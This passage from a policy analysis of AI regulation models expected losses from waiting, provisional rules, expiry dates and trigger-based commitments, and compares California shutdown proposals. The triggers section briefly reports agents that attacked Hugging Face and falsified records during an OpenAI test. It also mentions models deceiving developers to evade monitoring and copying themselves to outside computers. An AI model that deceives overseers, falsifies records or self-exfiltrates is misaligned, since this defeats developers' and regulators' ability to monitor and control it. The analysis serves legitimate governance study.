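The example can test whether information is enough. The improved study detects 95 per cent of dangerous cases and gives false alarms in 10 per cent of safe ones. Of 100 regulators who start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that the systems are dangerous, 19 get a correct alarm, 8 get a false one, and 1 gets no alarm although the systems are dangerous.

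If the regulator waits and imposes the rule only after an alarm, the average loss falls from 6.56 + 16*q* to 3.16 + 19*q*. With a provisional rule, it falls from 8.56 to 5.16, and with a permanent rule, it stays at 10.

| Lock-in probability *q* | Wait, original study | Wait, improved study | Provisional rule, original study | Provisional rule, improved study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | 3.16 | 8.56 | 5.16 |
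| 10% | 8.16 | 5.06 | 8.56 | 5.16 |
| 20% | 9.76 | 6.96 | 8.56 | 5.16 |
| 30% | 11.36 | 8.86 | 8.56 | 5.16 |
| 50% | 14.56 | 12.66 | 8.56 | 5.16 |

With the improved study, waiting beats a permanent rule as long as *q* is below 36 per cent, up from 21.5 per cent with the original study. Better evidence therefore strengthens the case against a permanent rule today. But waiting beats a provisional rule only up to a *q* of 10.5 per cent, down from 12.5. This limit falls because the improved study gives a correct alarm in 19 per cent of cases instead of 16, and a correct alarm is useful only if the regulator can still prevent the harm.

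These figures therefore support choosing transparency laws over a permanent restriction, but they support choosing them over a temporary restriction only if *q* is low.

The improvement is worth having even without a restriction. It saves 3.4 − 3*q* for a regulator who waits, or 3.1 if *q* is 10 per cent, which is more than the provisional rule costs during the delay. Reporting duties are unlikely to cost that much. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Detailed audits would cost more, and disclosure can expose trade secrets.

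Most of the benefit comes from catching a larger share of the dangerous systems. Halving the false alarms while still missing a fifth of those systems would save only 0.64. So a reporting law should focus on what companies might otherwise miss or conceal, even if this produces fewer documents about systems that everyone already thinks are safe.

### Limits with an expiry date

A legislature can attach an expiry date to a restriction, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. An unnecessary rule then ends even if the legislature does nothing after the evidence is reassuring, but a necessary rule also ends if the legislature fails to act on evidence of danger.

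Suppose that, without an expiry date, the legislature has an even chance of failing to repeal the rule after a quiet result. With the improved study, this adds 2.42 to the provisional rule's average loss. An expiry date set for the end of the study avoids that loss, but it would add 16.84 if the legislature always failed to renew the rule after an alarm. The expiry date is therefore worth having only if the chance of a failed renewal is below about 14 per cent. With the original study, the limit was about 5 per cent because so many of its quiet results were wrong, so better evidence strengthens the case for an expiry date.

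A Congress that passes 27 laws in a year could easily fail to renew a rule more than 14 per cent of the time. One solution is to let an agency extend the restriction for a fixed period if the agency makes a finding specified in the law. Another is an adaptive speed limit like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, which rises as evidence comes in and needs no repeal.

### How triggers fail

By contrast, a commitment with a trigger imposes a restriction only after a stated finding. Winter and Bullock call these "if-then commitments" and prefer them to fixed rules for an uncertain technology. Such commitments also have a political advantage, because people who disagree about the danger can agree on a trigger if the sceptics among them expect that nothing will set it off. Gan's ceiling on monthly risk would need a trigger of this kind, because someone has to decide when a company has reached the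 ceiling.

A trigger can fail to lead to action when it should. If *q* is 10 per cent and a regulator who waits has the improved study, a 21 per cent chance that an alarm leads to no action cancels all the benefit of the improvement.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident triggers only a report, but it shows how hard it is to avoid vague wording. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, so the exclusion may not apply. It is also a matter of opinion whether the attack showed a material increase in the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the developer is the first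 to judge.

A more precise trigger, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, would leave less to argue about. But it would miss any danger that took a different form, just as SB 1047's cost threshold would have missed DeepSeek's model.

Self-assessment weakens a trigger even when its wording is clear. Suppose the company interprets the improved study's results and dismisses half of all alarms, true and false. If it then reports no alarm, the chance of danger is still 12 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold for action, so even an excellent test can't reassure the regulator if the company decides what counts as a failure. This can happen even when staff are honest. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

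Companies can also abandon a trigger, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development. The pressure to do so is greatest when a rival is close behind, because that is when stopping hurts the company most. A law that bound every developer in the country would remove some of that pressure, though foreign rivals would remain. A legislature could still postpone the duty, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI systems.

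The proposals now before California differ mainly in who would decide to suspend or shut down a dangerous model. Anthropic would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's use or further development once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic damage. This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but confirming the danger and then persuading a judge could take up much of the time available to act. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a serious threat arises, which could be faster but relies more on the developer's judgement. The governor's panel would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and would require developers to show beforehand that they could carry out the shutdown.

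An emergency power of this kind could make waiting safer. If it cut *q* from 20 to 10 per cent, the average loss from waiting with the improved study would fall from 6.96 to 5.06, just below the provisional rule's 5.16. The power would help much less once a model's weights were public, a limit that OpenAI pointed out to the state.
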